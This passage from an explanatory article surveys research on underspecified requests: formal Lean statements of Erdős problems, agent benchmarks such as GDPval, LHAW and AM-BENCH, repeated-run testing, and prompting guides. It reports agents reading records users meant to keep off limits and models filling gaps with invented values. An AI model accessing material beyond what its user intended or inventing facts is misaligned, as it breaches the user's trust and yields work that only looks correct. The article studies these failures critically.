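It is easy to see why the problem needs the first and last of these. If $k$ is 3, then $f(n)$ has to be 1-power-free, which means that no prime divides it at all. Only 1 and −1 have this property, and a polynomial with highest power 3 can take those values only a few times. The last condition rules out examples such as

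$$f(n) = n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3)(n+4) + 8.$$

Here $k$ is 5, so the question is whether $f(n)$ is 3-power-free infinitely often. But the product of five consecutive whole numbers is always a multiple of 120, and therefore of 8. Adding 8 gives another multiple of 8, and 8 is 2 cubed, so $f(n)$ is never 3-power-free. A specialist might exclude such cases without thinking to mention them, but an author writing in Lean has to state the exclusion.

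### What a proof checker cannot check

Lean checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, and it ignores the ordinary-language version of the problem, which appears in the file only as a comment. Like its source, the formal version of Problem 728 in this collection originally lacked the upper limit. For any $\varepsilon$ below 1, Lean would therefore have correctly accepted $a = b = n = 1$ as a solution, because these values satisfy the formal statement. The fraction is 1, and because the logarithm of 1 is 0, the condition on $a+b$ reduces to $2 > 1$ for any $C$.

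Machine checking still settles disputes like the one over Problem 1051, and a reader who trusts the checker has to examine only the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof. Reviewers who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics examine every contribution to the collection, but an audit of 100 statements still found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Seven changed the problem slightly without making it easier, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended.

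Trying to solve a problem can expose errors in its statement that reviewers miss. The maintainers regularly run AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that searches for Lean proofs, on the whole collection to try to prove or disprove the statements. When they check the results by hand, they mostly find faulty statements. A draft of Problem 918 required certain parts of an infinite graph to need exactly a given infinite number of colors, whereas an early paper by Erdős and András Hajnal also allowed them to need fewer. AlphaProof found a trivial solution to the draft, which helped reveal the discrepancy.

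This method works best when the error makes a problem suspiciously easy or plainly false. It is less likely to catch the seven statements in the audit that were still at least as hard as the originals. It would not have caught Problem 75, where the solution to the flawed version was substantial. The maintainers therefore also test definitions on simple cases. For example, a test that $x + 1$ has only odd coefficients would have failed under the faulty polynomial definition before anyone tried to prove a theorem with it.

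Writing the formal statement before anyone has a solution also helps, because nobody can then adjust the statement to fit the answer. The collection already held a formal statement of the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomials, when a counterexample appeared in July 2026, and a formal proof confirmed the counterexample against that statement. A statement written in advance can still be wrong, so the maintainers inspect it by hand whenever someone submits a proof of an open conjecture.

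## Office work and research reports: what happens when details are left out

A mathematician can check a proof against a written problem statement, but someone who asks a colleague for a payroll or a sales report rarely writes down everything the colleague needs to know. Laban and colleagues simulated conversations in which the missing facts came in later messages, but in office work they may never come, so whoever does the task has to find them, guess them or ask.

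### GPT-5 with shorter instructions

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares models' work with that of professionals in 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the models' products with the human one without being told which was which.

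The requests normally included everything needed to do the work. In a side experiment, the researchers cut them to an average of 42% of their original length. The shorter versions left out where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem, and details of the expected format. Experts judged GPT-5's work to be worse when it got the shorter requests, and the model had particular trouble working out the context.

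The experiment removed several kinds of detail together, so it can't show which ones mattered most. It is also dated. GPT-5's win rate against professionals was 39.0% with full requests, and by December 2025 Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, was discussing a rate of 70.9%. A model with that higher rate might supply missing details better than GPT-5 did.

GDPval also offers a way to estimate what a poor request costs. Suppose an expert gives a task to a model, reviews the result, and does the work by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

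$$T = M + R + (1 - w)H$$

where $M$ is the model's working time, $R$ is the time to review its work, $w$ is the chance that the work is good enough, and $H$ is the time to do the task by hand. On the 220 tasks, $R$ averaged 109 minutes and $H$ averaged 404. If missing details lower $w$ by 10 percentage points, the expected time rises by about 40 minutes. An expert could therefore spend up to 40 minutes on a fuller request that prevents this and still come out ahead. But the formula assumes that the reviewer recognizes every bad result, and some omissions produce results that look fine.

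### What researchers leave out of their questions

A deep research agent repeatedly searches for sources, reads what it finds and writes a long report with citations. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested how such an agent's reports change when the question leaves out a detail.

To find out what people omit in practice, they had three junior researchers use one such agent, DR Tulu, for two weeks. The researchers revised and resubmitted a question when the report wasn't what they wanted. In 176 of 203 pairs of first and final questions, the final question included a detail that the first lacked. Of these 176 first questions, 45% lacked a limit on the scope, such as a period, place or population; 37% lacked a precise technical term; and 33% lacked a preference, such as a comparison or a format. About a fifth lacked more than one kind of detail.

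These percentages cover only three people, and only questions that needed revising. Some of the added details may have come from reading the first report, in which case the researcher couldn't have included them at the start.

Wen and colleagues then had a language model remove the same kinds of detail from questions in three benchmarks, and checked the rewrites by hand. Three agents answered both the complete and the shortened questions. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored every report on how well it met the needs stated in the complete question. The table gives scores out of 100, averaged across the three agents and calculated from the paper's figures.

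| Benchmark | Complete question | No preferences | No scope | No precise terms | None of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | 74.7 | 65.1 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 28.1 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | 48.0 | 47.1 | 42.6 | 44.3 | 29.7 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 42.6 | 41.7 | 38.5 | 34.4 | 24.4 |

Removing the precise terms lowered scores the most on two benchmarks, and removing the scope lowered them the most on the third. Removing preferences had the least effect, although only 27 ResearchQA questions had any to remove. Removing all three kinds of detail lowered the agents' scores by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and the benchmark.

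On ScholarQA-Bench, removing all the details at once lowered the score by 18 points, while the drops from removing three kinds of detail separately add up to only 10. One possible reason is that the details overlap. For example, a species name also indicates the field of study, so an agent may not need the field stated if it has the name. The comparison is rough because the averages cover different sets of questions and the most severe rewrites may have removed more than the other three combined.

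Two questions show why the same kind of omission can greatly lower one report's score and leave another's unchanged. The first asked about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients who bleed after a tonsillectomy. When the question didn't mention the surgery, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 83 to 42. The second asked how methotrexate treats "moderate-to-severe" eczema. When the question left out the severity, the report still covered severe cases and kept its perfect score.

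The effect of replacing technical terms with general ones also varied. When a question said "a fungus" instead of naming a species that traps worms in nets, the agent considered several kinds of fungi, and the score fell from 75 to 25. But when a question about purifying biogas said "a base" and "a mineral adsorbent" instead of sodium hydroxide and zeolite, the agent still wrote about both. The score rose from 59 to 84, probably because of ordinary variation between reports.

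### Reliable citations for the wrong question

Removing details did not make citations measurably less reliable. Wen and colleagues calculated the share of cited documents that supported the claims attached to them. When all three kinds of detail were missing, that share went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4, and neither change was statistically significant. The third agent, Tongyi-DR, doesn't provide explicit citations.

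This makes sense because a citation check compares a claim with its source, not with what the user wanted to know. An agent that writes about bleeding in the lungs can find good evidence on that topic even if the user meant to ask about something else. A user who checks the citations can therefore tell whether the report is accurate, but not whether it answers the right question. Although omissions didn't make the citations worse, about half of DR Tulu's cited documents failed to support their claims even when the question was complete.

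The agents' searches suggest how the reports drifted. When a question lacked details, the agents' search queries contained fewer words from the question and more that didn't come from the question, earlier searches or the documents found so far. The agents apparently drew on what they had learned in training instead. They also switched between aspects of the subject more often and narrowed their searches less.

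### Asking, assuming or missing the gap

Wen and colleagues sorted the responses by whether the agent asked the user for the missing information, stated an assumption and continued, or showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. The table covers the questions that lacked all three kinds of detail, and each cell gives the range across the three benchmarks.

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
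|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| Tongyi-DR | 1–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

Stating an assumption did not lead to better reports. In three of the four kinds of shortened question, runs that stated an assumption lost more of their score than runs that missed the gap. This doesn't mean stating assumptions is harmful, because agents may notice a gap mainly when it is large, and a large gap lowers the score whatever the agent does. In the eczema example, there was hardly anything to notice.

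A stated assumption can still help in a way the score doesn't measure. If a report begins "I assume you mean bleeding in the lungs," a surgeon can stop reading and correct the question. The study can't show how much asking helps, because nobody answered the agents' questions.

### How critical and how guessable a detail is

The fungus and the zeolite differ in how easily an agent can guess the missing word. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, built a test around this difference, using long tasks for agents. They distinguish four kinds of information:

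- The goal is what to produce and what counts as finished.
- Constraints are the rules and limits, such as a budget or a date range.
- Inputs are the data, files and tools to use.
- Context, in this test, means background knowledge such as jargon and company rules.

A language model first picks out the details in a complete request and gives each one two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is how badly the task goes wrong if the agent uses the wrong value. Guessability is how easily the agent can recover the right value from elsewhere. Together they give the priority of a detail:

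$$\text{priority} = \text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability})$$

One of their tasks is to prepare a company's April payroll. The request specifies a folder, an attendance file and a document with salary rates. Each employee's total earnings must go in a new spreadsheet called "april-payroll.xlsx," with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings." In the table below, the scores for the attendance file come from the paper's example, and those for the spreadsheet's name follow the paper's scoring instructions. The last two rows are invented additions to the request.

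| Detail | Kind | Criticality | Guessability | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the attendance file | Input | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Name of the new spreadsheet | Goal | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Overtime rate of 1.5 after 40 hours a week | Context | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Earnings rounded to the nearest cent | Constraint | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

An agent can find the attendance file by looking in the folder, though it might open the wrong month's. If the overtime rule isn't written down, the agent can't look it up. It would enter $900 instead of $950 for an employee who worked 45 hours in a week at $20 an hour, and the spreadsheet would still look complete.

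In the next step, a model rewrites the request without one or two of the details. One rewrite of the payroll task leaves out the instruction to calculate total earnings. Pu and colleagues expected a good agent to ask what to calculate, but the heading "Total Earnings" makes the answer nearly obvious. Predicted scores can be wrong in this way, so the researchers also ran agents several times on every rewrite. They called a gap outcome-critical if every run failed, divergent if the results varied, and benign if every run succeeded. In one benign case, the request no longer specified that a job description was for a new graduate in software engineering.

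They also discarded rewrites that had become different but complete tasks. For example, removing the ages from "Find all users between 18 and 34" leaves "Find all users," which an agent can do perfectly. Discarding these rewrites was sensible in a test of whether agents recover missing information, because nothing in such a request indicates that anything is missing. For the same reason, this may be one of the most troublesome kinds of omission in practice. The mathematicians who grade answers to Erdős problems also see it, when a missing condition turns a hard question into an easy one.

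The final test has 285 rewritten tasks from three collections. In one collection, MCP-Atlas, agents use tools such as databases and search services. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, each solved 87% to 100% of the complete tasks in at least one of three runs. With details deleted, they solved 39% to 47%. When they could ask a simulated user who knew the missing details, they solved 65% to 78%, although the prompt had warned them that information might be missing.

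The overall drop, from near 100% to under 50%, depends on which gaps the researchers chose to include. Half of the 100 rewrites in this collection were outcome-critical, and the five models solved only 8% to 14% of those without asking. They solved 90% to 100% of the benign ones. Nobody knows the mix in real office requests, so the drop is not an estimate of how often an incomplete request fails.

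Averaged over the five models, the success rate was about 33% when a constraint was missing, 40% when an input was missing, 43% when a goal was missing and 83% when background knowledge was missing. The last figure comes from only 12 rewrites, but it suggests that models can fill in much of the jargon and many of the conventions that people leave out, though probably not a company's own overtime rule.

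Replacing a detail with vague words did more harm than deleting it. In one spreadsheet task, the original request asked for sky-blue header cells and gave the exact color code. The version without that detail asked only for a change of color, and the vague version asked for "a specific shade of blue." When Gemini 3 Flash was tested on office tasks, its success rate was 29.6% when details were deleted and 19.2% when they were made vague. Pu and colleagues suggest that a vague phrase encourages an agent to make a confident guess, while an obvious gap may prompt it to look for the missing information.

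### Unfinished work and broken constraints

Most tests give one score for the result. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separately measured whether an agent completed the task and whether it obeyed the restrictions its user intended, and counted the agent as successful only if it did both.

They wrote one complete version and six incomplete versions of each of 48 tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or reporting on visits to a website. In each incomplete version, the goal, the context or a constraint was either ambiguous or missing. Context means the sources, items and tools to use, so it includes most of what *LHAW* calls inputs. Constraints are mainly rules about access, such as which records the agent must not open. They tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its prompt). They ran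 each version three times with every combination of model and harness, for a total of 20,160 runs.

| Version of the request | Completed the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
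| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents mostly failed to finish the task when the request left out the goal. For example, one complete request was to count the lines in a file and submit the number. Without the goal, the request only named the file and listed what not to do with it, so an agent could hardly have guessed that the user wanted a line count.

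Stopping is often the right response to such a request. In 31.8% of the runs with a missing goal, the agent asked for more information, but nobody replied and the run counted as incomplete. To estimate the effect of a reply, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each of these runs with the same system's average result on the complete task, which raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6%. A good part of the failure therefore occurred because nobody was there to answer, although in most runs the agent never asked.

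Agents were less successful when the context was unclear. They also processed 69% more tokens than with the complete request when the context was ambiguous and 55% more when it was missing, probably because they had to search for sources and compare them.

With an unclear constraint, agents finished about as often as with the complete request, but they usually broke the constraint. Among completed runs, 77.5% violated it when it was ambiguous or missing, against 5.6% for gaps in the goal and 8.0% for gaps in the context. When the constraint was missing altogether, every completed run violated it. (These happened to be 77.5% of all the runs with a missing constraint, so the same number appears in the table with a different meaning.)

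Agents asked for information in only 4.9% of the runs with a missing constraint, so replies would have raised success only from 0% to an estimated 3.2%. When agents did ask, a reply would have made about 65% of those runs succeed, not much below the 76% for missing goals. The agents had little reason to ask because, unlike a request with no goal, a request with a missing constraint doesn't look incomplete. The task just appears not to have that constraint.

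In this test, missing information did more harm than ambiguous information for all three kinds. This seems to contradict *LHAW*'s finding about vague wording, but the two studies use similar words for different changes. The phrase "a specific shade of blue" hides nearly all of the original detail, while the ambiguous requests in *AM-BENCH* keep part of it. For example, an ambiguous constraint might still forbid opening secret material without specifying which files are secret. Keeping part of a rule seems better than omitting it, but replacing a value with a vague phrase may be worse than leaving it out.

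Of the five models, the two that did best on complete requests did worst, on average, on the six incomplete versions. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from about 84% to 17.0%, and GPT-5.6 Luna's from about 82% to 13.6%. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest average on the incomplete versions, at 24.8%. Crediting the models for runs in which they asked a question did not change the ranking. A company that picks a model by its score on well-specified tasks may therefore not get the one that best handles its employees' actual requests.

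### Why a broken constraint is harder to notice

A manager who asks an agent for a payroll spreadsheet will notice if it is missing. But if the agent opened employees' medical records to find out why they were absent, the payroll could still be correct, and the manager couldn't tell from the spreadsheet what the agent had read.

This happened in one of Huang and colleagues' tasks, a report on visits to a website. DeepSeek V4 Pro produced the report 12 times, six from a complete request and six from a request with an ambiguous constraint. All 12 reports were identical, character for character, but in 5 of the runs the agent had read material the user meant to keep off limits. Only the log of the agent's actions showed this. An expert could spend 109 minutes reviewing such a report, the average in GDPval, and find nothing wrong with it.

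Running the task again doesn't help either. For each combination of task, model and harness, the researchers compared the three runs:

| Version of the request | Completed at least once in three runs | Completed all three times |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 85.2% | 68.0% |
| Goal missing | 25.8% | 3.6% |
| Constraint missing | 86.7% | 67.0% |

When a request leaves out the goal, an agent that finishes the task once will usually fail on another run, which warns the user that the request is unclear. When the request leaves out a constraint, the agent finishes as consistently as it does with the complete request, so the system looks reliable to the user.

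Some constraints, such as a five-page limit or a sky-blue header, are visible in the finished document, and a user who forgot to mention one will probably remember on seeing the result. *AM-BENCH* deals mainly with rules about access, which concern how the agent does the work. The overtime rule falls in between, because its effect is in the spreadsheet but only someone who recalculates an employee's pay will find it.

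### Whether these tests exaggerate

People also work from incomplete instructions, but an employee who prepares the April payroll has probably seen the one for March. They know the overtime rule, the usual layout and who will read the result, and they can ask a colleague. The agents had none of this, so a test that removes a detail from the request may remove the agent's only source for it.

None of the four studies compared models with people who received the same shortened requests. In GDPval, the experts whose work served as the standard had written the tasks themselves. The studies therefore show that missing details make agents' work worse, but not whether people would cope better. The fairest comparison would be with a contractor on their first day, who knows the profession but not the company.

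Some of the tests do more than remove details. In Huang and colleagues' meeting task, the complete request forbids the agent from opening protected profiles and validation files. The version with a missing constraint drops this rule and adds an instruction to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful." The researchers also changed the descriptions of two tools. In one, they replaced a warning that the tool exposes protected credentials and isn't needed with an offer of the complete validation file for the task. A conscientious employee would probably open the file too. The finding that every completed run broke a missing constraint is therefore partly a result of how the researchers wrote the requests, and shouldn't be read as a measure of how careless agents are.

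Automatic checks can be stricter than a manager would be. *LHAW*'s scoring instructions count a wrong file name as a failure of the whole task, though few managers would reject a correct payroll called "payroll-april.xlsx." In one *AM-BENCH* run, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a website report that passed the checks on its content, but the run counted as incomplete because the agent had skipped a required step and used an extra tool. The same checks were applied to complete requests, so strictness can't explain the whole difference in results between complete and incomplete requests. But an agent that doesn't know the required steps or file names is more likely to fail these checks, so the difference looks larger than it would if a manager judged the work.

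The tests may also understate the problem. The researchers removed details from complete requests, while a real user may never have worked out what a complete request would include. GDPval excluded tasks that depend heavily on unwritten knowledge or on communication between people, where a short request probably leaves out the most. *LHAW* excluded requests that look complete but ask for the wrong thing. It also warned agents about missing information before measuring how much their questions helped. Prompts can change how often agents ask questions, so an agent without such a warning may ask less often.

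Shared knowledge also depends partly on what the agent can access. An agent that can open the March payroll can copy its columns, and may be able to work out the overtime rate from the hours and the pay. Earlier work often reveals goals, inputs and company conventions in this way. It usually doesn't reveal a rule against opening certain files, because the March payroll looks the same whether or not the person who prepared it read the medical records.

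## How to write and test the specification of an expert task

An agent can't learn from last month's payroll that employees' medical records are off limits, so someone has to put that rule in the request. A specification is a written statement of what a task is for, what to work from, what the terms mean, what is forbidden, and how to recognize a good result. The cases so far suggest seven parts:

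| Part | What it settles | Case that shows its value |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What decision or document the answer is for | Snell wanted his insurer to defend a lawsuit, which is a separate question from whether it must pay damages |
| Inputs | Which documents and data to use | Snell's insurance application decided his case, but the judge's prompts left it out |
| Definitions | What the important terms mean | Trading volume rose in dollars and fell in shares |
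| Constraints | What the model must not do | Agents produced a correct website report after reading material that was off limits |
| Decision rule | Which findings lead to which conclusion | Claude Code's supportive verdicts rose from 2 to 18 of 20 while its estimates changed little |
| Output | The form of the answer, and whether to give one reading or several | Bard gave two meanings of "landscaping," which a yes or no would have hidden |
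| Missing information | Whether to ask, assume or stop | A question that left out a tonsillectomy produced a report about bleeding in the lungs |

The purpose should explain what the answer is for without including a desired result. "The board will decide in May whether to close the plant" does this, while "show that we should close the plant" can lead to a selective analysis. Few requests need all seven parts. For example, a request to shorten a paragraph can leave out the decision rule.

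### Why running the same prompt again is a weak test

*When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) shows that testing a specification by submitting it several times and checking whether the answers match can be misleading. Biologists often compare how active each gene is in two groups of samples, then pick out the genes that differ. Riasat gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a fixed table of such results and asked for a ranked list of 20 genes, using two wordings and ten runs of each.

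Each wording gave nearly the same list every time. But the overlap between the two wordings' lists was 0.08 for Gemini, 0.74 for ChatGPT and 1.00 for Claude, measured as the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on at least one. With 20 genes on each list, that means about 3, 17 and 20 genes in common. Running one Gemini prompt ten times would not have revealed how much the list depended on the wording.

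Riasat concedes that the wordings differed in emphasis, since one stressed statistical significance and the other the size of the difference. Those are two ways to rank genes, and Gemini may have followed each instruction as written. The result is weak evidence of a fault in the model, but a good reason to state the ranking rule.

Stable lists were also often wrong. On a task with borderline genes, ChatGPT gave the same list in all ten runs, but the list shared only about 5 of 20 genes with the standard statistical analysis. Claude's lists shared no genes with that analysis on any of the three tasks that Riasat scored against it, and in a separate check Claude returned 20 gene names per run that weren't in the table. Claude may have failed so completely because it wasn't reading the table properly, but its runs still agreed with one another.

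*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) reports the same problem in programming. The study used 378 beginner-level Python exercises in three damaged versions: ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B each wrote ten programs per task. A model's ten programs all produced matching outputs on every test input for 50.3% to 73.0% of the damaged tasks, depending on the model and the kind of damage. For the incomplete versions alone, the range was 50.3% to 66.1%.

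Some of those programs were right, because a model can guess a missing detail correctly. But for 23% to 55% of the damaged tasks, all ten programs agreed and were wrong, compared with about 10% of the original tasks. One original exercise asks for the largest value in a list that mixes numbers and text. The models consistently returned the largest number, but the intended answer was the largest whole number. For a list containing 4, 7.5 and "cat," they would return 7.5 instead of 4, and running them again would repeat the mistake.

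A formula in the paper gives the limits of repetition. If $k$ runs of one prompt all give the same answer, then with confidence $1-\delta$ the chance of a different answer on the next run is at most

$$\varepsilon = 1 - \delta^{1/k}$$

If a prompt produces the same answer ten times, the chance that the next answer will differ could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Getting that upper limit below 1% takes about 300 identical answers. Repeated runs test only the exact prompt submitted, so they don't show how the answer would change if the prompt were reworded or a missing fact were added.

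Running a request more than once sometimes reveals that it is vague. Kowal, in *Stop Asking AI for Answers*, describes pasting a draft article and a checklist into two new chats with the same model. The recommendation was not to publish in one chat and to publish at once in the other, because the model interpreted criteria such as dry humor differently each time. Disagreement between runs is a useful warning, but a request can still be vague when the runs agree.

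### Asking the model what is missing

A user can have the model ask questions before it answers. Kowal suggests asking the model what decisions it will have to make and where the question can be read in more than one way. In the office tests, agents recovered roughly half of the lost success when a simulated user answered their questions.

Richter and Papadakis got a smaller gain. GPT-4.1-mini solved 32.7% of the incomplete exercises without asking questions and 51.3% when it could ask them, compared with about 76% of the original exercises. Their setup, copied from an existing method, had the model ask a question only when its own programs disagreed. For 32.3% of the incomplete exercises, the programs agreed on a wrong solution, so the model asked nothing. A user should therefore request questions every time, not only after seeing conflicting answers.

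Models also ask too few questions. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built problems that lack a known number of facts needed for the solution. In most of them, the model could request facts one at a time from a fixed list. On the logic problems, models almost never judged an incomplete problem to be complete. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number missing more than four times as often as they overestimated it. When they had to name the missing facts in advance, no model identified exactly the right two in more than 40% of problems, or the right three in more than 20%. In conversation, they often stopped asking before they had enough information to answer.

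A poor first question did little harm if the model kept asking questions. Order mattered more in problems built from medical guidelines, where one finding determines which test is relevant next. There, asking in the wrong order lowered accuracy even when the model eventually obtained every fact. The fixed list makes these problems easier than real work in one respect, because a lawyer or doctor can't give the model a list of everything that might matter. After answering a first round of questions, the expert can usefully ask the model again what could still change the result, though the specification may still be incomplete when the questions stop.

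Telling a model to stop when information is missing does not always work. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) told open reasoning models that a task might lack information and that, if it did, they should abstain by declining to answer or asking for clarification. The models abstained correctly less often than both people and the instruction-following versions of the same models. On the unanswerable questions, the reasoning models typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but then continued, sometimes using an invented number.

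The researchers then trained four small models, rewarding correct answers and correct abstentions and penalizing reasoning that continued after the model had identified a gap. Correct abstentions rose by about 17 percentage points, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3. This is encouraging, but none of the models had more than 8 billion parameters. A professional can't retrain a commercial model, but can still check its answer for values that don't appear in any of the inputs.

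The tests of research agents suggest that requiring stated assumptions is the weakest of these remedies for improving the first answer, but it helps the reader catch a wrong guess. For long tasks, Anthropic's *A Field Guide to Claude Fable*, a July 2026 article by staff member Thariq Shihipar, suggests a running log. When the agent has to depart from the plan, it picks the conservative option, records the departure and continues. The log is useful when stopping would waste hours of work, but the agent can record only the departures it recognizes.

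### Expert roles, tips and threats

Many people begin a prompt by assigning a role, such as "You are an experienced contract lawyer." *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested this on six open models with 12 role descriptions of different lengths. Accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, was 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one.

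Giving a model a role did help with some written tasks, which another model graded out of 10. Scores rose by 0.65 for extracting information from a text and by 0.60 for science and engineering questions, but fell by 0.65 for coding. In one example, a small Mistral model correctly answered 35/36 when asked for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. When given the role of a mathematician, it counted nine outcomes with a total below 3 instead of one, and got the answer wrong. Hu and colleagues suggest that a role strengthens skills that models learn from being trained to follow instructions, such as matching a tone or format, but interferes with recalling facts.

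That explanation is plausible but unproven, and the strongest commercial models may behave differently. In two reasoning models, the role's subject hardly mattered. Any role improved scores for reasoning, coding and science, perhaps because a longer prompt led to more reasoning. A role seems reasonable for setting the tone of a letter, but not for adding knowledge. For example, "You are a contract lawyer" doesn't specify which country's law applies.

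Offering models tips or threatening them also did not significantly improve results on hard tests, according to Wharton's *Research and Insights*, a page of summaries from the University of Pennsylvania's business school. These changes sometimes had a large effect on a single question, but the researchers could not predict which questions would benefit. They also found that asking a reasoning model to think step by step brought only small gains and took 20% to 80% longer.

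### What Anthropic and OpenAI recommend

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, compares the model to a brilliant new employee who doesn't know the company's habits. Its main test is to show the prompt to a colleague who knows little about the task. If the colleague would be confused, the model will be too. This works well for gaps that are noticeable from the prompt alone, but it is less likely to catch a missing constraint, because a colleague who has never heard of the constraint won't notice that it's missing.

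Anthropic also advises giving the reason for a rule. In its example, a rule against ellipses comes with the reason that software will read the text aloud and can't pronounce them. The model can then avoid other unpronounceable symbols that the rule doesn't mention. Anthropic recommends putting long documents above the question and asking the model to quote the relevant passages before it answers.

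OpenAI puts more emphasis on brevity. Its guide for ordinary users describes four optional building blocks for a prompt (goal, context, output and boundaries), according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new prompting guide tells users to stop overthinking*. The guide advises users to start with the result they want and describe the process only when it matters. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* likewise warns that older prompts often prescribe too many steps, which can narrow the model's search or make its answers mechanical.

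Anthropic and OpenAI disagree less than this suggests. A good specification can be long without prescribing how to do the work, because most of it describes what counts as a correct result. Anthropic recommends numbered steps only where their order or completeness matters. It claims that giving the model a role affects behavior and tone, which fits the evidence. The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back* notes that roles have returned to the top of OpenAI's suggested structure. OpenAI's four blocks have a notable gap for expert work, because none is specifically for definitions, a decision rule or handling missing information.

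OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that when information is missing, GPT-6 Astra fills routine gaps itself and asks when the answer could change the outcome. It also offers developers instructions that make the model ask less and act more. Anthropic supplies similar instructions, as well as some that have the opposite effect. Developers can put such instructions in an application's settings, where the user never sees them, so a professional whose tool never asks questions might check how the developer set it up. The guides are useful for learning how the companies expect their models to behave, but they mostly give advice without the measurements behind it.

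### A supply contract, from first request to specification

In this invented example, a furniture retailer wants to drop a supplier that delivered only 300 of the 500 chairs due in August 2026. On October 12, the retailer's lawyer attaches the supply contract and writes:

> Can my client terminate this contract? The supplier keeps letting them down.

The model answers yes, because clause 11 lets either side end the contract on six months' notice without giving a reason. This answer is correct, but it doesn't help a client who wants to end the contract now. The trivial solution to Erdős Problem 728 was likewise correct but not useful.

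"Terminate" is ambiguous here. The lawyer means clause 12, which allows one side to end the contract immediately if the other commits a material breach and doesn't remedy it within 30 days of notice. The request also lacks three documents: the client's notice of breach, the August delivery record, and an amendment that gives the supplier 45 days to make up a delivery shortfall. It gives no date for the decision, and its second sentence hints at the hoped-for answer without adding a fact the model can use. The lawyer rewrites it:

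| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The client will decide today, October 12, 2026, whether to send a letter ending the contract immediately. Without a right to do so, the client could itself be in breach. |
| Inputs | Attached are the contract (March 2024), the amendment (January 2026), the notice of breach (September 3, 2026) and the August delivery record. Take the facts only from these. |
| Definitions | "End" means end immediately for breach under clause 12, not on six months' notice under clause 11. "Material breach" has the meaning in clause 1. English law applies. |
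| Constraints | Do not draft the letter or contact anyone. Quote the words you rely on, with the document and clause. |
| Decision rule | Answer "yes" if the documents show that every condition in clause 12 is met today, "no" if they show that one is not, and "cannot tell" otherwise. |
| Output | Give the verdict, the evidence for each condition, and the earliest date on which the client could end the contract. List any other right to end it separately. |
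| Missing information | First list any fact or document that could change the verdict. Put each assumption next to the step it affects. |

Under clause 1, a shortfall of more than 20% in any month is a material breach. The August shortfall was 40%, so the verdict depends on whether the time to remedy it has run out.

### Twelve runs of the same specification

The lawyer tests the specification with three wordings of the question, two orders of the documents and two repeats of each combination, starting a new conversation every time. Everything else in the specification stays the same. The results are:

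| Question | Oldest document first | Newest document first |
|---|---|---|
| May the client end the contract today? | no, no | yes, no |
| Does the client have the right to end the contract today? | no, no | yes, yes |
| Are all the conditions for ending the contract met today? | no, no | yes, yes |

Twelve runs make 66 pairs. Sorting the pairs by what differed between the two prompts shows where the disagreement comes from:

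| Difference between the two prompts | Pairs that agree | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| Wording only | 20 of 24 | 83% |
| Order only | 2 of 12 | 17% |
| Wording and order | 4 of 24 | 17% |
| All pairs | 31 of 66 | 47% |

Changing the wording made no difference beyond run-to-run variation, but changing the order usually reversed the verdict. By October 12, 39 days had passed since the date on the notice. The quotations show that all five "yes" answers applied the 30 days in clause 12, and all seven "no" answers applied the amendment's 45. When the newest document came first, the contract came last, and the model mostly applied the last period it had read.

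The lawyer then finds in the amendment's final paragraph that the amendment prevails wherever it conflicts with the contract, so the "yes" answers are wrong. A majority vote would have given the right verdict by 7 to 5, but only because half of the runs happened to use the better order. The lawyer adds a sentence about which document prevails and changes nothing else, so that the next round will show the effect of that sentence alone. Yang's stepwise test of the vaccine request isolated the effect of a change in the same way.

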